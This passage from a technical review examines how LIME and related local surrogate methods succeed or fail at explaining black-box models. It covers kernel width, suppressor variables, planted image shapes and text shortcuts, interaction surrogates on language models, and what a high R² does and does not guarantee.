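In the next example, the black box outputs 1 inside a circle of radius 1 centred at (1, 0), and the input to explain is (1, 1), at the top of the circle. Both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The boundary is horizontal at this input, so a faithful local explanation gives almost all the weight to x₂.

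| Kernel width | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | −3.99 | 0.63 |
| 1.06, the default for two features | 0.28 | −0.25 | 0.31 |
| 2.37, the default for ten features | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.23 |

The narrow neighbourhood covers a short, nearly straight piece of the edge, so the fit is about as good as a linear fit to a threshold can be. The widest neighbourhood is centred at (0.15, 0.15), to the left of the circle's centre. Most of the circle lies to the right of that point, so the surrogate depends mainly on x₁. This is the wrong feature, and the black box has no noise or trained component that could have caused the error.

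The error disappears if the circle is centred on the data mean, because the neighbourhood then shifts along the radius through the input and the weights keep the right proportions. At the edge point (1, 0) of such a circle, the wide kernel gives x₁ a weight of −0.06 instead of −3.99, and R² is 0.01, but x₁ is correctly the only feature with any weight. A tester who used this circle would therefore see weak explanations but miss the wrong ones that an off-centre circle can produce.

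### Moons and other drawn boundaries

Several papers show the same kind of error on the two-moons data, a standard set of points forming two interlocking crescents. To illustrate their software in *FAT Forensics*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach (2019) fitted a linear surrogate without bins near the end of one crescent. The black box's boundary was almost vertical there, so only the horizontal feature mattered locally. The surrogate's boundary was tilted, so it also gave weight to the vertical feature. Sokol and colleagues attribute the tilt to the distribution of the data and note that it is hard to find a general rule for weighting the samples to avoid it. A small decision tree separated the arm of the crescent much more precisely.

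The picture shows one input, chosen for illustration, but *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) reports measurements on similar data. The score measured how well each linear surrogate matched a random forest close to the explained input. LIME averaged 0.89 with its default kernel width and 0.96 with a narrower one. The paper's own method, which samples around the decision boundary, averaged 0.97. Most of LIME's shortfall on the crescents was therefore due to the size of the neighbourhood, and a straight line was good enough once the neighbourhood was small.

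No single radius is correct, though. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) trained a neural network on the same kind of data and fitted 500 surrogates at each of a range of radii, each on a fresh sample from the neighbourhood. The accuracy and coefficients changed with the radius. The paper argues for treating locality as a continuum and examining how the explanation changes as the neighbourhood grows. For the circle above, a user could see the main weight shift from x₂ to x₁.

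*Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (Lahiri and Edakunni, 2020) tests surrogates on a support vector classifier with a curved boundary between two classes. LIME's linear surrogate agreed with the classifier on 90% of LIME's own samples. The paper's proposed surrogate, a decision tree with a linear model in each leaf, agreed on 96% of samples from its own generator, a neural network that imitates the data near the input. Both the surrogate and the samples differ between these results, and the second set of samples may have been easier to classify.

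They also fitted both surrogates to the same LIME samples, with random forests trained on real data as the black boxes. Using the same samples isolates the effect of the straight line. Across four classification data sets, the linear fit matched the forest's label on 88% to 93% of samples, compared with 97% to 99% for the tree of linear models. On three regression data sets, the linear fit's typical error was 0.46 to 0.83 standard deviations of the forest's output, compared with 0.33 to 0.56 for the tree.

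Surrogates that fit better didn't reliably identify more of the right features. Lahiri and Edakunni trained shallow decision trees on three data sets and treated the features on an input's path through the tree as the correct explanation. They checked how many of these features each explainer ranked in its top half. Guessing would place about half of them there.

| Data set | LIME | Tree of linear models |
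|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Heart disease | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.98 | 0.82 |

LIME did about as well on two data sets and clearly better on the third. This agrees with the threshold calculation, in which a linear surrogate points in the right direction even though it fits a step poorly.

### Errors on a linear black box

Kernel width can distort an explanation even when the black box is linear. In their first analysis of LIME, Garreau and von Luxburg tested the rule 10x₁ − 10x₂, which uses two of ten features, with quartile bins, 10,000 samples and a kernel width of 1. LIME gave the two features weights of 11.4 and −4.1, although their true coefficients have the same size. Each weight is proportional to the feature's true coefficient, but the constant differs between features because it depends on where the input lies in its bin. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude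 that users should not rely much on the sizes of the weights.

When they changed the kernel width to 0.53, the weight of x₂ fell to 0 while x₁ kept its weight. As in their five-bin experiment, the weight is 0 when the feature's averages inside and outside the input's bin are equal. Changing the kernel width moves the centre of the neighbourhood along the feature, and the two averages are equal when the centre reaches the midpoint of the bin.

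For a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the centre is at x/(1 + σ²). The quartile just above the mean runs from 0 to 0.67 and has its midpoint at 0.34. For a value of 0.5, the centre reaches that midpoint at σ = 0.69. The outer quartiles are unbounded and so have no midpoint, and if a value is closer to the mean than its bin's midpoint, the centre never reaches that midpoint. Only about 24% of values therefore have a width that switches them off, and all of those widths are below 1.

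This result overstates the risk for users of the LIME package, because Garreau and von Luxburg replaced the package's count of out-of-bin features with a smoother distance between raw values. With the package's distance, the width has no effect on the weights for a linear black box, just as it had none for the sum of squares.

The width can still matter for other black boxes. In their later paper, Garreau and von Luxburg explained a smooth nonlinear model trained on wine data, repeating each explanation 100 times with 1,000 samples. The weights were 0 at a width of 0 and settled to constant values at large widths. In between, the weight of one feature changed sign.

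Their first analysis also proves that the surrogate's error at the explained input generally stays above zero, however many samples LIME draws. When LIME bins features, the surrogate returns the average output over the input's bin instead of the output at the input. For the one-feature black box 10x and an input of 2, LIME's samples in the input's bin, the top quartile, average 1.38, so the surrogate returns 13.8 while the black box returns 20.

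Replacing each feature with a yes-or-no column can lower R² sharply. For a black box that sums ten standard normal features with equal coefficients, the package's default settings give an R² of a little under 0.6 if every feature of the input is in an outer quartile, and about 0.03 if every feature is in a middle one. The black box is exactly linear, so the low score comes entirely from this replacement.

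### Very narrow kernels

A narrower kernel makes a smooth curve look straighter, but it leaves few samples with meaningful weight, as it did for XOR. For an input at the data mean with ten features and binning off, 5,000 samples carry about as much information as 4,460 equally weighted ones at the default width of 2.37, 360 at a width of 0.75, and less than one at 0.3. The earlier figures for narrow kernels on the parabola, threshold and circle assume that enough samples remain, which is realistic for one or two features but not for ten.

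The experiments in *s-LIME* show what a user sees when this happens. They explain a random forest trained on the 13 features of a wine data set, again with binning off. At a kernel width of 0.1, every weight in the explanation was 0, because nearly all of the kernel weight fell on the explained input, and a single point cannot determine a slope. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. For two inputs that the paper examines in detail, R² never exceeded about 0.6 and did not rise steadily with the width.

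The paper's remedy, s-LIME, draws the samples near the input. For tabular data, it uses a normal distribution centred on the input, with the chosen width as its standard deviation, and weights the samples equally. If the black box is smooth, the surrogate's weights approach the black box's true slopes as the width shrinks. For the parabola at 1, s-LIME gives a weight of 2 at every width, but R² falls from 0.995 at a width of 0.1 to 0.78 at 0.75 and 0.26 at 2.37, where the neighbourhood extends far beyond most of the data.

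The *s-LIME* paper compares the two methods on real data, using the width that gives each its highest average R². COMPAS is a data set on criminal defendants' risk of reoffending.

| Data set | Black box | R², s-LIME | R², LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Diabetes | Neural network | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Diabetes | Decision tree | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Diabetes | Random forest | 0.62 | 0.58 |
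| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| COMPAS | Decision tree | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| COMPAS | Random forest | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Sampling near the input helped on the smooth models, in some cases greatly, and made almost no difference on the trees and forests. All the tree and forest scores are below 0.64, the maximum for a single threshold. A forest can score higher because many small steps can add up to something close to a slope, but the steps in these forests evidently didn't. According to the paper, s-LIME correctly returns a slope of 0 for such models when the width is small enough, which is useless as an explanation.

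When the black box was interpretable, the paper also measured what share of the model's important features each method found. On the COMPAS logistic regression, LIME found 52% and s-LIME found all of them. On the COMPAS decision tree, LIME found 65% and s-LIME found 66%.

### Separating the sampling from the straight line

LEMON, another variant of LIME, also samples directly from the neighbourhood. It picks a random direction from the explained input and then draws a distance from the distribution that the kernel implies, cutting off the far tail. All samples then get equal weight, and the surrogate is still linear. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) introduces HF-LIME, which keeps LEMON's sampling but replaces the linear surrogate with a sum of hinge functions, each flat up to some point and linear after it. Comparing the three methods therefore separates the effect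 of the sampling (LIME against LEMON) from the effect of allowing bends (LEMON against HF-LIME).

They ran all three on five data sets, with three kinds of black box and six kernel widths, and measured the root mean squared error of the predicted probabilities on 50,000 fresh samples around each input. For a neural network trained on the wine data, the errors were:

| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
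|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.70, the default | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

Averaged over the whole experiment, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. By this measure, sampling close to the input reduced error more than allowing the surrogate to curve. The curved surrogate helped little at a width of 0.1, where the linear fit was already good, as expected from the parabola.

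LIME's errors are large partly because of how the test is designed. The fresh samples surround the explained input in the same way as LEMON's and HF-LIME's training samples, but LIME with a wide kernel fits its surrogate near the data mean and therefore has to extrapolate. A constant guess of 0.5 for a probability is never wrong by more than 0.5, so an error of 0.811 means that LIME's surrogate returned values far outside the range from 0 to 1.

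The measure also does not account for how much the black box's output varies. For a simple probabilistic classifier on the breast cancer data, LEMON and HF-LIME both had errors of 0.001 at the default width, most likely because the classifier's output was nearly constant over that neighbourhood. Shrestha and colleagues report that HF-LIME consistently had the lowest error, but LEMON's error was lower in some cases, including the neural network on breast cancer data at the default width (0.228 against 0.287).

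### Deeper networks

Adding hidden layers is another way to make a black box less linear. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) trained neural networks with increasing numbers of hidden layers and measured the R² of a linear surrogate, an ordinary decision tree and a neural decision tree. They propose the neural decision tree, which has gradual splits instead of hard ones, as a replacement for the linear model. The linear surrogate's R² fell most steeply as layers were added. With three or more hidden layers, it was often below 0.2 and sometimes close to 0.

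The linear surrogate did less badly in the main experiment, which used a network with four hidden layers on eight data sets. Its R² ranged from 0.243 on handwritten digits to 0.886 on diabetes progression and averaged 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the neural decision tree. On California house prices the linear surrogate scored 0.297 against the tree's 0.960, but on house prices in Ames, Iowa, it was ahead, at 0.865 against 0.713. None of the eight linear scores was below 0.2, so the number of layers is evidently not enough to predict how badly a linear fit will do.

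Bouyahia and Kalogeratos conclude that linear models are fundamentally incapable of approximating the boundaries of deep networks. Their experiment doesn't support so strong a claim, because they varied the depth without shrinking the neighbourhood. A smooth network is nearly linear in a small enough neighbourhood, except where its slope is close to 0. The low scores show only that the deeper networks bend more at the scale of LIME's neighbourhood, which still matters to anyone who uses the default settings.

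Another of their comparisons also suggests that part of the shortfall comes from sampling. GLIME, a LIME variant, keeps a linear surrogate but builds the kernel into the sampling distribution, as LEMON does. It averaged 0.66 over the eight data sets. On breast cancer it scored 0.825, above ordinary LIME (0.527) and the neural decision tree (0.785). The methods may not have been scored on identical neighbourhoods, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much of the shortfall sampling explains.

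The s-LIME, HF-LIME and neural decision tree results all come from papers that propose a rival to LIME, and the researchers who proposed each rival chose the data sets, settings and measures. The comparisons are still useful for learning about linear fits, since several of the improved methods are also linear. But only the tests on interpretable models check explanations against a known answer.

### Kernel width and known informative features

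In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (September 2026), Conti, Daka and colleagues varied the kernel width on generated classification data with three informative features and seven redundant ones. Each redundant feature mixed the informative features with noise, and λ set the proportions, from a pure combination of the informative features at 0 to pure noise at 1. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 50 times on each of 50 inputs, and kept the three highest-ranked features from every run.

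Their score, the weight of evidence, compares two log-odds. It takes the share p of runs that return exactly the reference set of three features, and the prior probability of that set, which they put at 1/8:

weight of evidence = log(p/(1 − p)) + log 7

The score is 0 if one run in eight matches the reference set and infinite if every run does. Picking three of the ten features at random would match the set in only one run in 120 on average, so a positive score is good evidence that LIME found it. The score was computed for two reference sets, the three planted features and the three that ranked highest in the forest.

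When the redundant features contained little noise, LIME agreed much more with the forest's ranking than with the planted features, as a good explainer should, because the forest was relying on the redundant features. From λ = 0.70 upwards, the two scores were about the same, since the forest had to use the planted features. Between 0.50 and 0.70, LIME agreed more with the planted features than with the forest it was supposed to explain.

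Conti and colleagues examined this gap at λ = 0.65 by shrinking the kernel width in steps below its default. As the width shrank, the score against the forest's ranking moved closer to the score against the planted features. They suggest that the forest's output curves strongly around the explained inputs and that LIME averages over these curves when its neighbourhood is too large.

This is plausible, and the circle shows that a wide neighbourhood can move weight to the wrong feature. But they didn't measure the curvature, and the result has other possible explanations. LIME samples each feature independently, so it queries the forest on inputs where the redundant features contradict the informative ones, and a narrower kernel gives less weight to the most extreme of these. A random forest's output also changes in steps rather than smoothly, and a narrower kernel can make the explanation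 of a step worse. Repeating the test with a smooth black box, or with samples that preserve the correlations between features, would help separate these causes.

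## Planted patterns in images and text

A single pixel means little to a person, so for images LIME usually divides the picture into patches (superpixels) and gives each patch one weight. To make a sample, it keeps a random selection of patches and fills the others with a reference value such as grey. Each patch has a yes-or-no feature for whether it was kept, so no bins are needed. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, write the sample weight as exp(−k²/σ²), where k is the number of blanked patches. A patch's surrogate weight is then roughly the model's average output with the patch kept minus its average output with the patch blanked. The ground truth is a set of pixels, usually those covered by a shape the tester planted.

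### Shapes hidden in noise

The most thorough test of this kind is by Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*. They generated grey images of 64 by 64 pixels, 40,000 for each data set, containing a T or an L made of four equal squares. The class follows one of four rules:

- linear: a T near the top left means one class, and an L near the bottom right means the other
- multiplicative: the shapes and positions are the same, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it
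- moving: a thinner T or L appears anywhere in the image, in any of four rotations
- XOR: every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether their signs match

The background is independent noise in each pixel, noise smoothed so that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, or a photograph. Clark and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on each rule, and a logistic regression on the linear one. They set the strength of the shapes so that average test accuracy reached at least 80%. For the XOR rule, both networks reached 99.9% or 100% accuracy on every background.

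They applied sixteen explanation methods to correctly classified images only, and mainly used two scores. The first measures how far the importance would have to move to lie on the true pixels, rescaled so that 1 is perfect. The second is the share of the total importance that falls on the true pixels. Random importance would get a second score of about 0.2 for the three rules with fixed shapes, because the two shapes and their blurred edges cover about a fifth of the image. For the moving shapes, it would get about 0.05.

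Four baselines ignore the classifier: random numbers, the image itself, and two edge filters, Sobel and Laplace, which highlight abrupt changes in brightness. With smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly every explanation method on the moving shapes and on XOR. Clark and colleagues show the scores only in box plots, but they report that LIME often gave no sensible explanation for any of the three classifiers and did poorly under all four rules. LIME did better on a smaller version of the test with images of 8 by 8 pixels.

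LIME also struggled on the linear rule with a logistic regression, so its linear surrogate can't be the main cause. A more likely cause is too few samples. Clark and colleagues ran LIME with Captum's default settings. If these gave it as few samples as they give KernelSHAP, and each pixel was a feature, LIME had to fit 4,096 weights from a few dozen samples. The small images need only 64 weights, which would explain the better results there.

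The XOR images are also an easier test for a linear surrogate than XOR on tabular data. In a table, changing a feature flips it to its other value, and the effects cancel. Blanking a shape in an image removes it instead of flipping its sign. If the network computes something like the product of the two signed shapes, its output is near 1 when both are visible and near 0.5 when either is missing. This is an AND pattern, which a linear surrogate can detect. LIME's failure here is therefore weak evidence about whether it can handle XOR.

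The edge filter did well, but its score mainly measures how easy the shapes are to see, because the filter can't identify which of several edges a model uses. A sharp shape on a smooth background is almost all edge, and in the moving test the shapes had to be very prominent before the classifiers could learn them. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the results of that test.

### A pixel that cancels noise

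Most methods did worse with smoothed backgrounds than with independent noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressor variables, inputs that are unrelated to the label but help a model remove noise from other inputs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines a suppressor as an input that is independent of the label on its own but becomes dependent on it once another input is known.

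The smallest example has two inputs. Suppose one microphone records a signal s plus a hum d, and a second records only the hum:

x₁ = s + d  and  x₂ = d

Let x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s and d are independent with variance 1. The model has to recover s, which equals x₁ − x₂. x₁ alone explains half of the variance of s and x₂ alone explains none, but together they explain all of it. With binning off, LIME reports a linear black box's slopes, each multiplied by its input's standard deviation.

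| Input | Coefficient in the model | LIME's weight | Correlation with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = s + d | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| x₂ = d | −1 | −1.00 | 0 |

A user would conclude that the second microphone matters almost as much as the first, although it recorded none of the signal. Methods other than LIME have the same problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived by hand the outputs of a range of popular methods on a similar problem with two inputs and two classes. Most gave the suppressor some importance whenever the noise in the two inputs was correlated.

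In the images, a background pixel next to a shape can act as the second microphone, because smoothing gives it nearly the same noise as the pixels inside the shape. The classifiers probably used this. On the linear rule, logistic regression reached 100% accuracy with smoothed noise and 89.7% with independent noise, even though the shapes were weaker in the smoothed images.

### Whether the weight is a mistake

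Clark and colleagues require an important feature to have a statistical association with the label, so they count any importance outside the shapes as a false positive. They do this mainly because of how people use explanations. Gjølbye and colleagues give the example of a model that detects epilepsy from activity in one region of the brain and uses a probe in an unaffected region to subtract noise. A doctor who saw both regions highlighted might conclude that the disease involves both, or might distrust a model that is working well.

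*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor changes the model's output but not what the model predicts, so a recommendation based on the suppressor's weight would be useless. In the microphone example, muting the hum in x₂ alone would change the estimate of s but not s itself.

However, the model does use x₂. If s = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. If the second microphone fails and records 0, the output becomes 3. An engineer who wants to know what could break the model needs to see the weight on x₂, and an explanation without it would predict the wrong output. A surrogate is fitted to the black box's outputs without using the labels, so it cannot distinguish a suppressor from an input that carries the signal.

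The disagreement is about whether an explanation should describe the model or the data. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) draws the same distinction for whole networks. A surrogate can match a network's outputs closely and still miss the structure in the data that made the network better than a simpler model. The weight on x₂ is correct when the test is whether a surrogate describes its black box. It becomes an error when a reader takes it as information about the label, which many readers will do. The lower scores on smoothed backgrounds therefore mix real errors with accurate descriptions of the classifier and can't separate the two.

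### Turning weights into patterns

Gjølbye and colleagues propose a correction, PatternLocal, for users who want to know which inputs are related to the label. It extends an older method for linear models, which replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the two-microphone example, the output is s. Its covariance is 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, so the suppressor, x₂, drops out of the explanation.

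PatternLocal applies this to a local surrogate. It fits LIME or a similar method as usual, computes the surrogate's output ỹ on the training data, weights the rows by their closeness to the explained input, and reports

pattern of feature i = Cov(xᵢ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where λ is a penalty that stabilises the estimate. It uses the surrogate's output instead of the true label because the label would explain the task and not the model.

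One demonstration combines XOR with a suppressor. The inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. The best classifier takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The slopes of this product are s₂ for x₁, s₁ for x₂ and s₁ − s₂ for x₃. At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1 they are −1, 1 and 2, so the suppressor, x₃, has the largest weight. On 2,500 points, LIME, KernelSHAP and the plain gradient all gave x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

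The derivation of this result uses the covariances of the whole data set, and a weighted neighbourhood has the same covariances only if the kernel is wide. A kernel narrow enough to be local gives the suppressor, x₂, weight in the pattern again. In the microphone example, with normally distributed data and a Gaussian kernel of width h, the pattern for x₂ is −1/(1 + h²) times the pattern for x₁. This factor is −0.5 at a width of 1 and −0.1 at a width of 3.

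PatternLocal can also make the opposite mistake. If a third input copies s but the black box ignores it, PatternLocal with a wide kernel gives that input the same pattern as x₁, because it varies with the output just as much. This would mislead a user who wants to know what the model relies on.

Gjølbye and colleagues found that on the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat LIME and the other methods on XOR and on most of the moving shapes, but did no better than the edge filters on moving shapes with smoothed backgrounds. In a further XOR experiment, they gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. Every other method got worse while PatternLocal stayed level, as expected if suppressors caused the decline.

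Every method's settings were tuned on validation images to bring its explanations as close as possible to the planted shapes. Ordinary users can't do this because they have no planted shapes to compare against. PatternLocal also had four settings to tune, while LIME had one.

The second test used 7,500 brain scans of 128 by 128 pixels, each with three to five artificial lesions. A convolutional network classified the scans by whether their lesions were compact or irregular, with over 90% accuracy. Both scores below are errors, so lower is better. The first is the distance the importance has to move to match the lesions, and the second is the share of importance outside them. Gjølbye and colleagues computed both scores for all patches, and again for only those with an importance above 0.9, where 1 is the maximum.

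| Method | Distance, all | Share outside, all | Distance, above 0.9 | Share outside, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

With all patches counted, PatternLocal and LIME were the two worst methods for distance, behind even the edge filters. PatternLocal had the smallest distance only after the cut at 0.9. Even then, integrated gradients put less of its importance outside the lesions, though its results varied enormously between scans. The cut is reasonable, since people look at the brightest patches first. PatternLocal improved on LIME in every column, but a ranking that changes this much with the cut is weak support for the claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms other methods.

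### Planted words

For text, the features are words, and LIME deletes a word or replaces it with a placeholder. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) tested LIME on hand-written rules about which words are present, such as both "not" and "bad", or both "very" and "good". LIME reliably found the words the rules used. Anchors, another explanation method, looks for a few words that are enough to fix the prediction. It could leave "very" out of its explanation when the text contained one more occurrence of the word.

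Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted rules in trained classifiers. They added 20% more examples, with special words inserted, to two sets of film reviews and a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. In the simplest rule, one special word determines the label. In the second, that word determines the label only if another special word is also present. In the third, the order of two special words determines the label.

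They then checked that the models had learned the rules. LSTM and BERT models (an older and a newer type of language network) trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on examples where only the planted rule predicted the label, and models trained on the original data scored 50%. The score for an explanation was the share of the planted words among its top one or two. The ranges across the three data sets, with 3,000 samples for LIME, were:

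| Planted rule | LIME, LSTM | LIME, BERT | Gradient size, LSTM | Gradient size, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.99 |
| Word in context | 0.66–0.85 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Ordered pair | 0.66–0.85 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.96–1.00 |

LIME did far better than guessing, which would find about 1% of the planted pair in a 200-word review. It was nearly perfect on single words but often missed one word of a pair. More samples helped up to a point. On the longer film reviews, LIME's score for BERT on ordered pairs rose from 0.44 with 100 samples to 0.70 with 1,000, but only to 0.71 with 3,000. These figures come from one trained model per setting.

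Bastings and colleagues also tested examples in which the planted rule reversed the original label, and the results were very similar. This test addresses the possibility that the pair mattered less when the rest of the review already pointed to the same label.

LIME can identify both words in the planted ordered-pair rule, but it can't show that their order matters. It perturbs text by removing words, never by reordering them, and the rule no longer applies if either word is missing. Within LIME's samples the rule is therefore an AND of two words, so a user would get the same kind of explanation for "ordered pair" as for "word in context".

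Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, planted code words in the instructions of five recent decision models, which are language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers without writing any text. The test had 86 cases built from logical rules. KernelSHAP, extended to score pairs of words, found the right pair in 57% to 82% of the OR cases. When Delaunay fitted it to log-odds instead of probabilities, it found the right pair in 89% to 100% of them. With an OR rule, the probability is already close to its maximum when one code word is present, and log-odds are less compressed there. For AND rules, using log-odds instead of probabilities made little difference.

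### Linear and interaction surrogates on language models

Planted rules can be used to check whether an explanation is right, but not to measure how much real language models depend on interactions. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) measured this by comparing LIME with surrogates that include joint effects. In their example, "never fails to impress", a linear surrogate has to treat both "never" and "fails" as positive words. SPEX looks for a small number of important combinations without testing every possible combination, which would be impossible for a long text.

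They measured R² on 10,000 random maskings of each text, all weighted equally, so the figures differ from the weighted R² that LIME returns. They used a small sentiment classifier for the film reviews and a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's language model, for HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions need facts from several articles, and DROP questions need counting or arithmetic on a paragraph.

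| Text | Length | LIME | Linear plus all pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | too costly | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | too costly | 0.63 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The linear surrogate did worst where the answer depends on combining facts. On the short HotpotQA texts, adding triples of sentences to the pairs raised R² to 0.77, and also adding groups of four raised it to 0.84.

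SPEX needs tens of thousands of queries for each text. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this about tenfold by fitting boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on masked text and extracting the interactions from the trees. Its surrogate matched the models' outputs about 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear one. The tree-based fit kept improving with more queries after the linear fit had stopped.

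Butler and colleagues also listed the strongest effects for 20 inputs from a sentiment task and 20 from an image-captioning task. For each interaction on the list, they checked whether the smaller effects formed by leaving out one feature were listed too. On average, more than 80% were. A pure XOR of two words would have a joint effect and no separate ones, so XOR-like rules are probably rare in these two models. The average is somewhat inflated, though, because single-word effects automatically count as full successes. If the pattern holds, a linear surrogate will often identify the right words even when it fits badly.

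Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, improved on ProxySPEX across 54 data sets by extracting interactions from the trees exactly and, for smaller inputs, correcting for what the trees miss. Nonlinear surrogates also outperform linear ones when the features are not words. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) explains a language model's performance by the tasks or examples it was given. Its nonlinear surrogate scored over 42% better than linear ones on modular arithmetic and 25% better on a coin-flip reasoning task. These comparisons have no planted answers, so they show that linear surrogates fit worse, but not how often they identify the wrong words.

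## Whether a low fidelity score gives warning

LIME returns an R² with every explanation, so a user could pick a cutoff, distrust explanations that score below it and accept the rest. An explanation is wrong here if it gives no weight to a feature that the black box uses near the input, or ranks an unused feature above a used one. Right and wrong explanations can each score above or below the cutoff, and simple planted rules produce all four outcomes. The weights below assume that the samples count equally.

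| Outcome | Black box | Surrogate weights of the used features | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm | XOR of two features | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Missed alarm | 10x₁ + x₂x₃ | 10, 0 and 0 | 0.99 |
| False alarm | AND of five features | 0.063 each | 0.16 |
| Correct silence | sin(x₁) close to x₁ = 0 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

On XOR, the low score gives a correct warning, because the surrogate captures none of the structure and R² is 0. On the sine, the neighbourhood is centred on 0 with a spread of 0.3, where the curve is nearly straight. The surrogate weight of 0.96 is close to the true slope of 1, so the high score correctly indicates a good local fit.

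A low fidelity score is a false alarm for the five-way AND, because the explanation identifies the right features despite the poor fit. The same is true for an input far from a threshold. If the threshold lies two standard deviations from the centre of the neighbourhood, R² is only 0.13, but with 5,000 samples the right feature's weight is about 27 times the noise in the weights of the unused features.

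Whether a low score is a false alarm can depend on the choice of ground truth. At the bottom of a parabola, the surrogate weight and R² are both 0. The low score is a false alarm if the user wants the slope at that point, since the slope is 0, but a correct alarm if the user wants to know whether the feature matters.

### A dominant linear term

A surrogate can miss an interaction and still have a high R², and this matters because real models often combine a few strong, simple effects with weaker interactions. In 10x₁ + x₂x₃, with independent standard normal features, the linear term has variance 100 and the product has variance 1. The product is uncorrelated with each feature, so the surrogate gives x₂ and x₃ weights of 0, within sampling noise of about 0.024 with 5,000 samples. Its R² is 100/101, or about 0.99. At the input (0, 2, 2), the product makes the black box output 4, while the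 surrogate returns about 0.

If a replaces the coefficient 10, the formula becomes R² = a²/(a² + 1).

| Coefficient of x₁ | Weights of x₂ and x₃ | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0 and 0 | 0.99 |

The surrogate is equally wrong about x₂ and x₃ in every row. R² rises only because the part that the surrogate gets right grows.

With LIME's default kernel width, ten features and binning off, x₂ and x₃ each get a weight of 0.30 at (0, 2, 2), and R² is still 0.99. The user would see both features, but with weights 1/33 of x₁'s, when their true slopes are 1/5 of x₁'s.

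With the default bins, R² drops to a little under 0.6 when x₁ is in an outer quartile, because a single yes-or-no column approximates x₁ poorly. The weights of x₂ and x₃ are at most 0.057, against noise of about 0.2, so the explanation doesn't show their effects. The low R² doesn't indicate that these effects are missing, because a black box that computed only 10x₁ would get practically the same R².

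### What a high R² guarantees

The quantity 1 − R² is the share of the output's variation over the weighted neighbourhood that the surrogate fails to reproduce, whatever the cause. For the five-way AND, the missing 84% consists entirely of interactions among features already in the explanation, whereas for 10x₁ + x₂x₃, the missing 1% comes entirely from features that are not in it. R² alone is therefore not enough to identify the features responsible for the missing variation.

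A high score does still limit how much the features left out of the surrogate can matter. If the surrogate gives some features a weight of exactly 0, changing them can change the black box's output but not the surrogate's, so all the variation they produce ends up in the error. Together they can account for at most 1 − R² of the variation in the neighbourhood. For an R² of 0.99, that is no more than 1%, provided there are enough samples to measure R² accurately. There is no matching guarantee for low scores, as the AND rule shows.

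A term that shifts the output by a full standard deviation for one sample in a hundred accounts for only about 1% of the variation, but it can still matter to the person whose prediction is being explained. If a lender's model penalises one rare combination of circumstances, applicants with that combination could get an explanation that omits the penalty and still has an R² of 0.99.

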